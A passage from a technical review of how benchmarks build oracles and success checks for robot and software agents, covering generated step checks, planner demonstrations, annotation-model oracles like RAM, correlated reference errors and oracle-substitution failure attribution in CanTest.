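Most of the checks behind the 99% figure left out intermediate steps and tested mainly the final result. Simple checks like these are easier to get running, but they lack the detail that MANGO was meant to add, so the 99% is not a clear improvement. A high similarity score can also mislead, because one wrong object name can stop a check from running while changing very little of its text. On LIBERO_10, the version without assessors scored 0.86 for similarity, although only 11% of its checks could run.

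The full method took about 17 minutes to run all three stages on LIBERO_10, while the version with one model per stage took less than a minute. The extra time matters little if the tester writes the checks before testing starts.

Valle and colleagues then compared the generated checks with the benchmarks' own final-state checks. They used only the generated checks that could run, 79 of 100 for LIBERO_10 and 224 of 240 for RoboCasa. They applied each one to up to ten runs of its task, which produced 2,814 verdicts. The generated and final-state checks agreed in 91% of cases (782 of 790 on LIBERO_10 and 1,769 of 2,024 on RoboCasa). Of the runs that failed the final-state check, about 95% also failed the generated one.

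Perfect agreement would not be ideal, because the final-state checks pass lucky runs. Valle and colleagues inspected all 263 disagreements by hand. Nearly all came from RoboCasa, and most fell into these groups:

- In 85 cases, the language model had filled in a simulator function's parameters incorrectly, so the generated check failed a successful run.
- In 97 cases, the generated check passed a run that the final-state check failed. In 48 of them, the object went into its container and bounced out again. In the others, objects tended to stick to the robot's hand.
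- In 38 cases, the simulator's physics interfered with the task and the generated check failed a run that the final-state check passed.
- In three tasks, the generated check failed runs that had succeeded by luck, such as one where a cabinet door pushed a bottle inside. Valle and colleagues put these at 48, but their counts for the three tasks add up to 25.

Valle and colleagues blame the simulator for the objects that bounced out, saying this would not happen in the real world. But the objects ended up outside the container, and a tester would normally want those runs to fail. MANGO passed them because it keeps a step marked as complete once its condition has been met. Requiring runs to pass the final-state check as well would solve this.

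MANGO's main advantage is that it can identify the step where a run failed. To test this, Valle and colleagues watched videos of 336 failed runs and noted the first step that went wrong in each. The generated checks identified the same step in 78% of the runs, including all 96 from LIBERO_10 and 70% of the 240 from RoboCasa, where the simulator's functions gave only partial information about grasping and releasing.

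The first attempt had gone much worse, with 39% correct overall and 50% on LIBERO_10. People watching the videos found faults in two simulator functions. LIBERO's function for checking whether a robot had lifted an object measured height from the ground, so an object resting on a table could count as lifted. RoboCasa's function for the distance between the hand and an object did not measure from the centre of the hand. Valle and colleagues corrected both and repeated the experiment. The final-state checks had not exposed these faults. Without the videos, the wrong locations might have been mistaken for real findings about the robots.

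### What can go wrong when a language model writes the check

A mistake in a generated check affects every run of its task. On one RoboCasa task, the generated checks marked 24 of 32 successful runs as failures. The fourth LIBERO_10 task is putting the bowl in the drawer, judging by the order in which Valle and colleagues list the instructions. Only one of its ten generated checks could run, and it marked all ten runs it judged as failures, although four had succeeded.

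The assessors and judges don't remove this risk. In about 7% of its runs, MANGO reached the limit on revisions before the judge accepted a draft. All the models in the main version come from Google's Gemini family, so a reviewer may misinterpret an instruction in the same way as the generator. The program that tests whether a check runs doesn't rely on these models, but it can't detect a check that runs without errors and tests the wrong drawer.

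Trying each new check on runs known to be good is a safeguard that takes little effort. Liu and colleagues had people steer the robot arm through every LIBERO task and recorded 50 demonstrations of each. A check that rejects most of them is almost certainly wrong, and this test would probably have caught the faulty check on the fourth task. The tester also needs some bad runs, because a check that accepts everything would pass the first test.

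### Symbolic planners as experts

A symbolic planner can produce good runs without a person controlling the robot. It searches through facts, such as "the robot is holding the knife", rather than through positions as a navigation planner does. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For example, the robot can slice a potato only if it is holding a knife, and afterwards the potato is sliced. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current facts to the goal.

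*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a large set of household tasks in AI2-THOR. A program placed the robot and the objects at random and described the complete state of the room in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The Fast-Forward planner (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) then searched for a solution. It estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never undo anything.

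To complete the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", the robot fetches a knife, slices the potato, puts the knife down, picks up a slice, heats it in the microwave and carries it to the counter. The planner's privileged information includes the rules for how every action changes the room.

The program dropped a task if the planner found no solution or if the robot failed an action, for instance by opening a door onto itself. Shridhar and colleagues also replayed the finished demonstrations to confirm that they worked. The final set has 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 actions each.

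Crowd workers wrote the instructions only after the demonstrations had been recorded. They watched a video of each demonstration and described both the overall goal and the individual steps. At least three workers described each one, and others compared the descriptions and rejected any that didn't match the rest.

Because the solution came first, every instruction describes something that a robot has done. But the success check comes from the planner's goal, not the worker's words, and the two can differ. *RoboAgent*, which trains a household agent on ALFRED, reports substantial noise in the instructions and kept about 15,000 of 20,000 after discarding those that described the wrong object. In a later benchmark built from ALFRED, ambiguous instructions caused around 9% of the agent's failures. For example, the agent was told to get a "bottle" and chose a soap bottle when the check required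 a spray bottle.

Also, a successful demonstration proves only that a task is possible in the simulator where it ran. When *RoboAgent* converted ALFRED's plans for use in other simulated environments, about 16,000 of 21,000 ran to completion. Some of the rest failed because the environments did not quite match, and others ran out of steps, partly because the test deliberately included random exploration.

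### Checking the result or matching the actions

A reference plan, like a reference route, is usually only one of several good ones. An agent could put the knife down on a different surface or take a different slice of potato. Its actions would not match the plan, but a hot slice would still end up on the counter.

Shridhar and colleagues therefore judge success by the final state and accept any heated potato slice on any counter. *NeSyPr* (2025) gives the formal goal for a similar task with chilled lettuce, which in simplified form is:

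∃ *o*, *r*: Lettuce(*o*) ∧ Countertop(*r*) ∧ Cool(*o*) ∧ In(*o*, *r*)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the goal is true if some lettuce *o* is cool and rests on some countertop *r*. Because both conditions apply to the same *o*, an agent can't pass by chilling one piece of lettuce and putting another on the counter.

ALFRED also gives partial credit. The potato task has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of them and scores 50%. The score roughly measures how much of the task the agent completed, regardless of the order it worked in.

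The planner's actions are still useful for measuring efficiency. ALFRED weights its success score as SPL does, but compares the number of actions the agent took with the number in the demonstration. Shridhar and colleagues note that the planner's solutions aren't guaranteed to be the shortest, so an agent may use fewer actions than the demonstration, but it gets no extra credit for this. Five people who tried 100 of the tasks succeeded in 91% and had a weighted score of 86%, so their successful runs were nearly as short as the planner's.

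Using the planner to suggest the next action in the middle of a run is harder for these tasks than for navigation, where a single map of distances covers every position. The planner has to search again each time the agent departs from the plan, and sometimes no solution is left. For example, if the task is to wash an apple and put it in the fridge, an agent that slices the only apple in the room can no longer complete it. The planner can then show that the agent has made the task impossible, but there is no correct next action to suggest.

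Matching actions makes more sense when the instruction specifies them. ALFRED's step-by-step instructions include details such as which way to turn, but the final-state check doesn't test whether the agent followed them. As a compromise, MANGO checks states along the way instead of individual actions, though even this can be too strict. A robot that slid the bottle into the fridge without lifting it would fail at Pick, although the instruction never required lifting.

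### Software agents

Testers can check software agents in the same way, using an application's database or file system instead of a simulator. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, includes tasks such as texting Jane to confirm that you'll be there. It checks the result in the phone's system state, using the same mechanisms that the apps use to store their data. *WorkArena* (2024) has 33 kinds of office task, with 19,912 variations, on the business platform ServiceNow. According to *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025), the check for a product order tests whether the order contains the right items and specifications. *WorkArena++* (2024) notes that successful completion of every WorkArena task can be certified. These checks can have the same blind spots as those for robots. For example, a check that looked only for the message to Jane would also pass an agent that had texted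 everyone else in the address book. A scripted solution can serve the same purpose as ALFRED's planner. If a program carries out a known series of steps and the check passes, the task is possible and the check accepts at least one correct result. This is especially useful when a benchmark generates its tasks at random. AndroidWorld fills in names, phone numbers and dates at random and prepares the phone for each task, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld has no automated way to verify beforehand that every resulting task is feasible.

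## Can an annotation model supply the expected output for what an agent sees and remembers?

A planner's output is a route, so it can show that a robot turned away from the bathroom, but not that the robot had just mistaken a bath mat for a towel. A tester needs a description of what was in the camera image at that moment to judge perception, and a record of the earlier images as well to judge memory. CanTest, Chen and colleagues' testing method, gets both from the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), an annotation model that returns a list of labels for an image.

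RAM can catch many of an agent's mistakes, but it misses about a third of the labels in ordinary photographs of common objects. Its errors also affect agents unequally, because an agent that makes the same errors as RAM will appear to have made none.

### Scoring what the agent sees

At each step, CanTest compares the agent's labels and bounding boxes (rectangles around objects) with the expected ones. A language model rates how far apart the two labels are in meaning, from 0 for synonyms to 1 for a contradiction. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two boxes match. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes get 1 and boxes that don't overlap get 0. The perception error is the average of distance minus IoU:

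εᵖ = (1/*N*) · Σ (*dₙ* − IoU*ₙ*)

*N* is the number of objects in the view, and *dₙ* is the distance between the two labels for object *n*. An agent that gets every label and box exactly right scores −1, and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose the view contains a table and a towel. The table has a distance of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.7, for a score of −0.6. The towel has a distance of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.2, for a score of 0.6. The average is 0 because the good result for the table cancels out the mistake about the towel. An agent that was mediocre on both objects, with a distance of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.4 for each, would also average 0. If the instruction was to find the towel, the tester needs the towel's own score.

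A good box can also make up for a bad label. The language model's instructions set the distance between "bed" and "microwave" at 0.9, so an agent that draws a perfect box around a bed but labels it "microwave" scores −0.1. That is better than the 0 it would get for labeling the bed correctly but putting the box in the wrong place. Reporting the two terms separately would avoid both problems.

Chen and colleagues use a language model to compare labels because an exact word match would count "sofa" and "couch" as different objects. Their instructions include reference distances, such as 0.3 between "desk" and "table" and 0.6 between "cabinet" and "refrigerator". But the instructions are inconsistent about "table" and "dining table", which are 0.01 apart in the rules and 0.10 apart in the worked example. This difference is small, but the same pair of labels could similarly get different scores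 at different steps. A tester could prevent this by having the language model rate each pair once and storing the answer.

CanTest also needs a threshold above which a score counts as an error, and the paper doesn't give one. The right threshold depends on how often RAM itself is wrong.

### Scoring what the agent remembers

For memory, CanTest stores the labels from every earlier step in order. The language model then compares the agent's description of what it remembers with this record and gives a similarity *s* between 0 and 1. The memory error is:

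εᵐ = 1 − *s*

A memory can be a short summary and still score well. Under the instructions, a memory scores about 0.8 if it leaves out minor details, 0.5 if it is partly right but misses important things or adds false ones, and 0 if it contradicts the record. For example, an agent that remembers a microwave in a bedroom scores 0 if the record contains only a hallway and a bathroom with a sink. The order of events counts only if the agent mentions an order.

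This score can count a perception error as a memory error. Suppose the robot mistakes a bath mat for a towel at step 12 and still remembers a towel at step 40. Its memory has worked correctly, but the record contains a bath mat, so CanTest reports a memory error. Comparing the memory with the agent's own earlier labels would test memory alone. CanTest partly compensates by attributing a failed run to the earliest error that caused it, which here would probably be the perception error.

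The record has to come from the views the agent had, although the instructions describe it as coming from the "ground-truth route". An agent can't remember rooms that only the planner's route passes through.

Some agents don't store memories as text. One is MGDM, which is among the three agents that Chen and colleagues test. *Towards Long-Horizon Vision-Language Navigation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MGDM as an agent designed for instructions with several stages. Its short-term memory is a series of numerical encodings of past images, and when the memory is full, MGDM averages neighbouring entries to make room. A tester has to turn these numbers into a description before the language model can judge them, and a mistake in that conversion would look like a memory error. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the descriptions.

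### Where the boxes come from

Chen and colleagues write that RAM supplies both the labels and the boxes. But RAM is a tagging model, so its labels apply to the whole image. Its output for a bathroom might be "towel, sink, mirror", with no locations. To locate objects, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Recognize Anything*, suggest combining RAM with Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a piece of text, and Segment Anything, which outlines objects without naming them. CanTest's boxes presumably came from a second such model, but the paper doesn't name one. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a detector, and its errors would affect the scores along with RAM's.

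Tags also don't show how many objects there are. Six chairs in a dining room get a single tag, "chair", and Zhang and colleagues list counting among RAM's weaknesses. The perception formula needs a label and a box for each chair, and a rule for matching the agent's chairs to the oracle's.

*The All-Seeing Project* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a more complete labelling system, which illustrates the work involved. Several detectors propose boxes. If a new box overlaps heavily with an existing one, the system discards the new box but keeps its labels. Captioning and language models suggest further labels, and another model matches these to the boxes. People check and correct a sample of the results, and the developers use the corrections to improve the models.

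Calculating the overlap also requires boxes from the agent, but MGDM doesn't draw any. It encodes each image as numerical features and passes them to a language model. A tester would have to attach a detector to the agent, and might then blame the agent for the detector's mistakes.

### How accurate the labels are

Two figures describe a tagging model's accuracy. Precision is the share of its labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that it finds. RAM's largest version has these scores on three sets of images that people had labelled:

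- On COCO, which covers 80 common categories, precision is 82.9% and recall is 66.4%.
- On a selection of 214 common categories from OpenImages, precision is 80.3% and recall is 75.7%.
- On ADE20K, which has 150 categories and many very small objects, precision is 53.2% and recall is 50.0%.

The COCO result may slightly overstate RAM's performance. RAM learned from the captions of 14 million images, most of them from the web, and its developers then fine-tuned it on COCO's captions. It had therefore already processed images of the same kind, though not COCO's object labels.

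These error rates have a large effect on CanTest's scores. Suppose an agent correctly labels and boxes every object in a set of images like COCO's, producing 100 labels. RAM finds 66 of them, misses 34 and adds about 14 wrong ones. The language model's instructions set the distance at 0.8 when one side has no label. If *N* counts every label that either side produced, the agent scores −1 on 66 labels and 0.8 on the other 48, for an average of about −0.24, although it made no mistakes. With RAM's ADE20K figures, the average is about 0.17, which is worse than the score of the agent that got the towel wrong.

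RAM's accuracy in Habitat could be lower still. The simulator's images come from scanned buildings, and scans often have holes and smeared surfaces that don't appear in photographs.

Newer annotation models find more of the objects in an image. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared several models with human labels on COCO and on 251 categories of Objects365. They tested RAM++, an improved version of RAM, and Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that takes images and text. The table gives precision first and recall second.

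| Annotator | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| RAM++ | 89% / 55% | 66% / 24% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), one yes-or-no question per category | 76% / 92% | 46% / 80% |
| TagLLM with Qwen3-VL (8B) | 84% / 89% | 63% / 71% |
| TagLLM with Qwen3-VL (30B) | 88% / 88% | 68% / 68% |

TagLLM, Xie and colleagues' own method, first gives Qwen3-VL groups of categories that often occur together and has it pick out the ones in the image. It then asks a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate. It also replaces ambiguous category names with clearer descriptions, such as "mask" in Objects365, which means a face mask, and "tie", which means a necktie. TagLLM takes at least 16 times as much computing as RAM++ on COCO with the smaller model and 66 times as much on Objects365.

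Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the test. An oracle with low recall penalises agents for objects they correctly recognised, while one with low precision penalises them for not recognising objects that aren't there. On COCO, RAM++ rarely adds a wrong label but misses nearly half of the correct ones, so it would be a poor way to detect an agent inventing objects.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel COCO's 5,000 validation images, and the new labels covered 40% more objects. Most of the additions were small, partly hidden or crowded together. Some of the labels that count as RAM's mistakes may therefore be correct.

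### When the simulator's own labels are better

Chen and colleagues used HM3D Semantics' object labels to write their instructions but not to judge perception. The simulator can produce a version of each view that identifies every object by its own colour. The smallest rectangle around each colour gives the object's bounding box, and counting the colours of the chairs gives the number of chairs. The result is exact except where the people who labelled the buildings made mistakes. This seems a better oracle than RAM for checking the names and positions of objects in a labelled scene.

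The simulator's object list can be too strict a standard for what the agent should have recognised. If three pixels of a towel show behind a half-open door, the simulator will list a towel that no person could identify from the image. RAM is less likely to list the towel because it works from the same image as the agent. A tester can ignore objects below a minimum number of pixels, but this won't exclude a large object that is too dark to make out.

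An annotation model can also describe things that the labels leave out. For example, an object's name and room aren't enough to check whether an agent recognised the green door in "enter the green door". RAM's vocabulary of 6,449 tags includes attributes, actions and kinds of scene as well as objects. Some buildings have no object labels at all, because nobody has annotated the scan or because the robot is in a real house.

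The two sources work well together because the simulator can supply the objects, boxes and counts, and the annotation model can supply the attributes the simulator doesn't store.

### When the agent and the oracle make the same mistakes

An oracle's mistakes are a more serious problem when an agent makes the same ones. If RAM and the agent both label a bath mat "towel", the distance is 0 and CanTest records no error, while an agent that correctly labels it "bath mat" gets a worse score. If the oracle's mistakes were unrelated to the agents', they would make every agent look worse, but with enough tests the better agent would still usually come out ahead.

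Suppose the oracle identifies 80% of objects correctly. One agent also identifies 80% correctly and makes the same mistakes as the oracle, so it agrees with the oracle 100% of the time. A second agent identifies 90% correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to the oracle's. The second agent and the oracle will both be correct on 72% of the objects (0.9 × 0.8), and they will seldom give the same wrong answer on the rest. The second agent therefore scores nearly 30 points lower than the first, even though it is more accurate.

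Something similar happened in research on camera localisation, the task of working out a camera's position and direction from an image. People can't label these by eye, so benchmarks use pseudo ground truth from a reference algorithm. *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation* (Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the choice of reference algorithm affects which localisation method scores best.

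One of the datasets Brachmann and colleagues used was 7Scenes, a set of recordings of seven small indoor scenes. Its original reference camera positions came from KinectFusion, which aligns each new depth-camera measurement with a 3D model of the scene. The team computed a second set of positions with structure from motion. This technique finds distinctive points in ordinary colour images, matches them between images and works out which camera positions best explain where the points appear.

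Neither reference was clearly better, because each did best on the measure it was designed to optimise. Structure from motion placed the distinctive points more accurately, while the original positions lined up the depth measurements more accurately. The two sets of positions differed by centimetres, which matters because the benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it is within 5 cm and 5 degrees of the reference.

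The researchers tested six localisation methods against each reference. Active Search is an older method that uses the same kind of distinctive points as the structure-from-motion reference. DSAC* with depth is a neural network that, like KinectFusion, uses depth measurements. The table shows the share of images that each method located correctly under each reference, including a third reference in between the other two.

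| Reference | Active Search | DSAC* with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original (KinectFusion) | 68.7% | 94.7% |
| Original, with only the test positions adjusted | 79.5% | 93.2% |
| Structure from motion | 98.5% | 95.3% |

With the new reference, Active Search went from last place to first, and its score on one scene rose from 34.1% to 99.6%. DSAC* with depth fell from first place to one of the last two, even though its score rose slightly, because the methods that resembled the new reference overtook it.

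Not all of this change comes from the scoring. The methods also use the reference positions of a separate set of training images to build their maps or train their networks, so switching the reference changed their inputs too. The adjusted reference avoids this complication because Brachmann and colleagues left the training positions alone and moved only the test positions, towards what structure from motion would favour. Active Search gained nearly 11 points without any change to its map. This large gain would not have been enough to put it ahead of DSAC* with depth.

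Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested are connected to the oracles used to test them. Song and colleagues used RAM's labels to generate step-by-step instructions for the dataset that accompanies MGDM. They also trained MGDM to imitate Habitat's greedy pathfinder, and CanTest's planning oracle also uses greedy pathfinding. Another agent, ApexNav (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), uses Grounding DINO to detect objects outside COCO's categories. RAM's developers had used Grounding DINO to clean RAM's training data.

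How much this helped the agents is unknown. MGDM's developers kept its image encoder fixed during training, so RAM's labels can't have changed the features the encoder extracts, but they could have influenced how MGDM's language model interprets those features. The connection through the pathfinder is more direct, because MGDM was trained to copy the same kind of route that the oracle uses as the expected output.

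The effect also occurs outside vision. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in texts in six languages. Two people had labelled nearly every text, and the benchmark's official answers came from their work. Experts had also labelled a sample from scratch. The researchers scored each annotator's labels against both sets of answers, as if the labels were a system's output, using F1, which combines precision and recall.

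The first annotator scored 91.6 against the official answers but 86.7 against the experts'. The second annotator's score fell less, from 88.8 to 86.8, so the first annotator's lead of nearly 3 points disappeared. In Hindi, the first annotator went from 4.0 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. The 1.3-point deficit could be due to chance, but the 5.3-point change is too large to be.

The cause was a default setting that nearly always kept the first annotator's version when the two annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed the text. The official answers were therefore partly copied from one of the outputs that Kulshreshtha and colleagues were scoring. They scored people's work rather than models', so the effect on a model's score could be larger or smaller.

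A faulty reference doesn't always change the ranking. When Penquitt and colleagues scored object detectors against their improved labels, the scores changed but the order stayed largely the same. This is probably because the missing labels were mostly for small or hidden objects, and their absence didn't favour any one detector. The ranking can become wrong when the reference's mistakes resemble those of only some systems.

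### How to check an annotation model

A tester can measure the oracle's accuracy directly by hand-labelling a sample of views. The views should come from the agents' own runs in many different buildings, since consecutive images from one run are nearly identical. If people agree with the oracle on 85% of 200 independent judgments, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues instead tested their oracles by checking whether the expected output could make a failed run succeed. They don't report how often RAM's labels matched human ones.

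The tester can use the same sample to check whether agents share the oracle's mistakes, by counting how often each agent gave the same wrong label in the cases where the oracle was wrong. If one agent gave the same wrong label in 60% of these cases and another in 10%, the tester shouldn't compare their perception scores.

A second safeguard is to score the agents against two unrelated annotators. The simulator's labels, which people made by looking at the scans, would pair better with RAM than RAM++ would, because RAM++ is a revision of RAM. If one agent does better under both annotators, the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of annotator. If the order changes, the tester should report both results. Brachmann and colleagues also suggest comparing only methods that resemble the reference to a similar degree, or loosening the threshold until the difference between references no longer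 matters. For perception, a looser threshold might mean accepting "table" for "desk".

Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing the range of scores an agent gets when it is graded against different references. If an agent labels 72% of objects correctly according to one annotator and 78% according to another, its score would be reported as 72–78%, and another agent that scored 75% would not be clearly better or worse.

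A person can also use disagreements between the annotators to choose which views to review, and skip most of the others. People sometimes disagree too. Penquitt and colleagues had at least 11 people classify each object and recorded the proportion who chose each label instead of a single answer. If six people choose "towel" and five choose "bath mat", the correct label is unclear from the image, and a robot shouldn't lose many points for either answer.

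## How can an oracle show which part of the agent caused a failure?

Many of an agent's errors make no difference to the result, so a list of them doesn't explain why a run failed. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 runs by teams of language-model agents. It found at least one mistake that had not decided the outcome in 75.2% of the failed runs and 54.3% of the successful ones.

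To find the errors that mattered, a tester can replace one of the agent's outputs with the oracle's, rerun the rest of the task and check whether the agent now succeeds. CanTest, from Chen and colleagues, uses this method, called oracle substitution, to attribute each failed run to perception, memory, planning or decision. A successful rerun shows that the correction would have made the run succeed, but it doesn't prove that the corrected part was at fault, because an oracle with access to the whole map can make up for mistakes elsewhere in the agent.

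Looking for the cause in a record of the run, without rerunning anything, has worked poorly. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which Chen and colleagues cite for the idea that only some errors are decisive, used failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automatic method picked the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The guidelines for the human annotators who supplied the correct answers allowed for some subjectivity and told them to choose the most serious mistake if several agents had made one.

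### How CanTest generates its tests

CanTest's language model writes instructions from the scene labels. Each instruction is one or two sentences long and ends at a particular object, as in "Walk to the mirror in the bathroom." It can't include coordinates, compass directions or vague goals such as "explore".

CanTest then searches for instructions that make the agent fail. It keeps a collection of earlier instructions, each with a score, and picks one with a probability proportional to its score. A language model changes the chosen instruction in one of two ways:

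- Mild mutation keeps the room and changes the object. "Move to the door of the bedroom" becomes "Walk to the bedside table in the bedroom."
- Aggressive mutation changes both the room and the object. The same instruction becomes "Walk to the dining table in the lobby."

If *F* is the instruction's score, the probability of a mild mutation is:

*pₘ* = (*F* − *F*ₘᵢₙ) / (*F*ₘₐₓ − *F*ₘᵢₙ)

CanTest always applies a mild mutation to the highest-scoring instruction in the collection and an aggressive mutation to the lowest-scoring one. The new instructions are therefore similar to those that have exposed a weakness and very different from those that haven't.

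The score has two parts:

*F* = *F*ᶠ + *λF*ᶜ

*F*ᶠ depends on whether the run failed, and *F*ᶜ is the size of the error that CanTest identifies as the cause, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weight *λ* is the average number of failures per capability divided by the number already attributed to the capability in question. If 40 failures have been attributed to perception and the average is 20, a new perception failure gets a weight of 0.5. This steers the search towards capabilities with fewer failures so far.

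The paper sets *F*ᶠ to 0 for a failure and 1 for a success, but these values are probably reversed. Successful runs get a total score of 0 regardless, so *F*ᶠ can only affect the scores of failed runs. With the printed values it would be 0 for all of those, and removing it would change nothing. But when Chen and colleagues removed it, CanTest found fewer failures.

### The oracles for planning and decisions

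The perception and memory oracles rely on RAM's labels, while the planning oracle relies on the expert's route. At step *t*, it compares the rest of that route with the one the agent intends to take:

εᵖˡ = 1 − nDTW(agent's planned route at *t*, expert's route from *t* onwards)

"From *t* onwards" could mean the rest of the expert's original route, or a new route from the agent's current position. Suppose a robot spends its first ten steps turning round to look at the room. An expert that started walking at once could be 2.5 m ahead by then. If CanTest used the rest of the original route, even a perfect plan from the robot's actual position would count as partly wrong. A new route avoids this, and the planner can get one from its existing map of distances.

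The decision oracle compares the action the agent chose, *Dₜ*, with the action that its own plan from the previous step called for, *Dₜ*ᵖˡ:

εᵈ = 1 − ‖*Dₜ* − *Dₜ*ᵖˡ‖

The formula makes sense only if the bars stand for similarity, so that the error is 0 when the agent follows its plan. If they stood for the size of a difference, as they normally do, two identical actions would have an error of 1.

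Unlike the planning oracle, this one uses no privileged information. It checks only whether the agent acts consistently with its plan, so following a terrible plan exactly produces no decision errors. But it counts a sensible change of mind as an error, such as when the agent plans to move forward, sees a chair in the way in the next image and turns instead. The rerun should usually show that this error didn't cause the failure, since making the agent walk into the chair is unlikely to make the run succeed.

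### From a list of errors to a single cause

CanTest attributes a failure in five steps:

1. It runs the agent on the instruction and continues only if the agent fails.
2. It compares the agent's outputs with the expected ones throughout the run and records each error as a capability and a time step, such as (perception, 10).
3. For each error, it goes back to that step, replaces the output with the oracle's and lets the agent finish the task. Everything before that step stays the same.
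4. If the agent now succeeds, CanTest marks the error as failure-inducing.
5. It blames the earliest failure-inducing error.

Suppose a robot has 80 steps to reach the towel in the bathroom. At step 10, it passes the open bathroom door and labels the towel inside "curtain". At step 30, at the far end of the hall, it plans a route into a bedroom, while the expert's route leads back to the bathroom. The robot is still searching the bedroom when it runs out of steps. CanTest tries each correction separately:

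| Correction | What the robot does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Searches the bedroom until step 80 | Failure |
| At step 10, "curtain" becomes "towel" | Enters the bathroom and stops at step 18 | Success |
| At step 30, the expert's route replaces the robot's plan | Walks back and stops by the towel at step 55 | Success |

Both errors are failure-inducing, so CanTest attributes the failure to the earlier one, perception at step 10. This is right because the robot had looked into the bathroom and seen no towel, which made its plan at step 30 reasonable. A developer who tried to improve its planning would be working on the wrong part.

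An 80-step run with four outputs per step can have up to 320 errors, and each one needs its own rerun. A tester who wants only the earliest error that caused the failure can test the errors in order and stop at the first rerun that succeeds.

Returning to an earlier step is fairly easy in a simulator, as long as the agent's memory is restored too, but it can be much harder elsewhere. *DoVer* (2025) describes a similar method for teams of language-model agents. The method tests a suspected cause by changing the run and continuing from there. It requires saved checkpoints, and adding them to two existing systems took considerable engineering work. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns corrected solutions to programming and mathematics problems, but for web-browsing tasks it uses a language model to predict whether the correction would have worked. This prediction is weaker evidence than a rerun, because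 a correction can look plausible and still fail.

Some runs need more than one correction. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which creates training data by correcting and rerunning failed attempts, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool with an invalid argument name. Correcting the name lets the call run, which may reveal that the agent also chose the wrong tool. MAGMA-GEN can therefore apply several corrections to the same run.

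CanTest corrects one error at a time, so it may find no failure-inducing error in a run with two independent faults. Chen and colleagues don't explain what happens to such runs. Every failure in their results is attributed to a capability, so either these runs never occurred or CanTest left them out.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested three agents in Habitat with HM3D scenes. The agents were ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego, which adds a memory for long tasks to a vision-language model. They compared CanTest with three other ways of generating tests, running each for four hours. One generated instructions at random. BehAVExplor, from research on self-driving cars, looks for varied behaviour. VLATest, designed for robot arms, changes the target, the distracting objects, the lighting and the camera angle. All three of these methods used CanTest's oracles to attribute the failures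 they found.

The table adds up the failures blamed on the four capabilities. The fractions suggest that the figures are averages over repeated experiments.

| Test generator | ApexNav | MGDM | Mem2Ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.8 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| BehAVExplor | 166.1 | 166.8 | 129.1 |
| VLATest | 203.1 | 198.3 | 174.8 |
| CanTest | 250.5 | 244.8 | 233.7 |

CanTest found 23.34% to 33.70% more failures than VLATest, the next-best method, and about three times as many as random generation. These figures compare failure counts rather than failure rates, because the paper doesn't report how many instructions each method tried.

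When the agent stood in front of the mirror it was looking for, didn't recognise it and walked away, CanTest attributed the failure to perception. It attributed another failure to memory. In that case, the agent was told to walk to the bed in another bedroom. It reached the second bedroom, but forgot that it had come from the first and left again.

CanTest's failure counts for each capability don't show which part of an agent is weakest, because *λ* steers the search towards equal counts. With random instructions, CanTest's oracles attributed more of ApexNav's failures to decision-making than to any other capability (24.8 of 80.8). With CanTest's own instructions, they attributed the most to perception (72.2 of 250.5). For Mem2Ego, the same change moved planning from the third most common cause of failure to the most common. The proportions from random tests are a better guide to what a developer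 should improve.

Some of ApexNav's failures may also come from how it received the instructions. Zhang and colleagues designed it to search for an object category, such as "bed", not to follow a sentence. If it receives only "bed" instead of "the bed in another bedroom", it may correctly stop at the bed in the room where it started and still fail the test. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they converted the instructions.

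They also checked whether CanTest was finding the same few problems again and again. They took 100 of the ApexNav failures found by CanTest and 100 found by the best other method, and sorted them by hand into eight types:

- missing an object or confusing it with another
- forgetting a place or mixing up the order of places
- taking a detour, going in circles or breaking a condition in the instruction
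- departing from the plan

CanTest's sample included all eight types, while the other sample had no mixed-up orders or circling. The difference is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of failures of each type. A type that makes up 2% of all failures will be missing by chance from about 13% of samples of 100.

The hand-sorted failures could have provided a more useful test. Each of the eight types belongs to one of the four capabilities, so the researchers could have checked how often CanTest attributed a failure to the same capability as a person did. They don't report this comparison.

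### Do the repair rates show that the oracles are accurate?

Chen and colleagues tested the oracles by trying to repair the failures. For each failure, they took the capability that the oracle identified as the cause, replaced its output with the expected output, and checked whether the agent succeeded. The table shows how often it did.

| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
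| ApexNav | 84.35% | 81.30% | 87.05% | 95.13% |
| MGDM | 83.53% | 82.35% | 86.41% | 94.90% |
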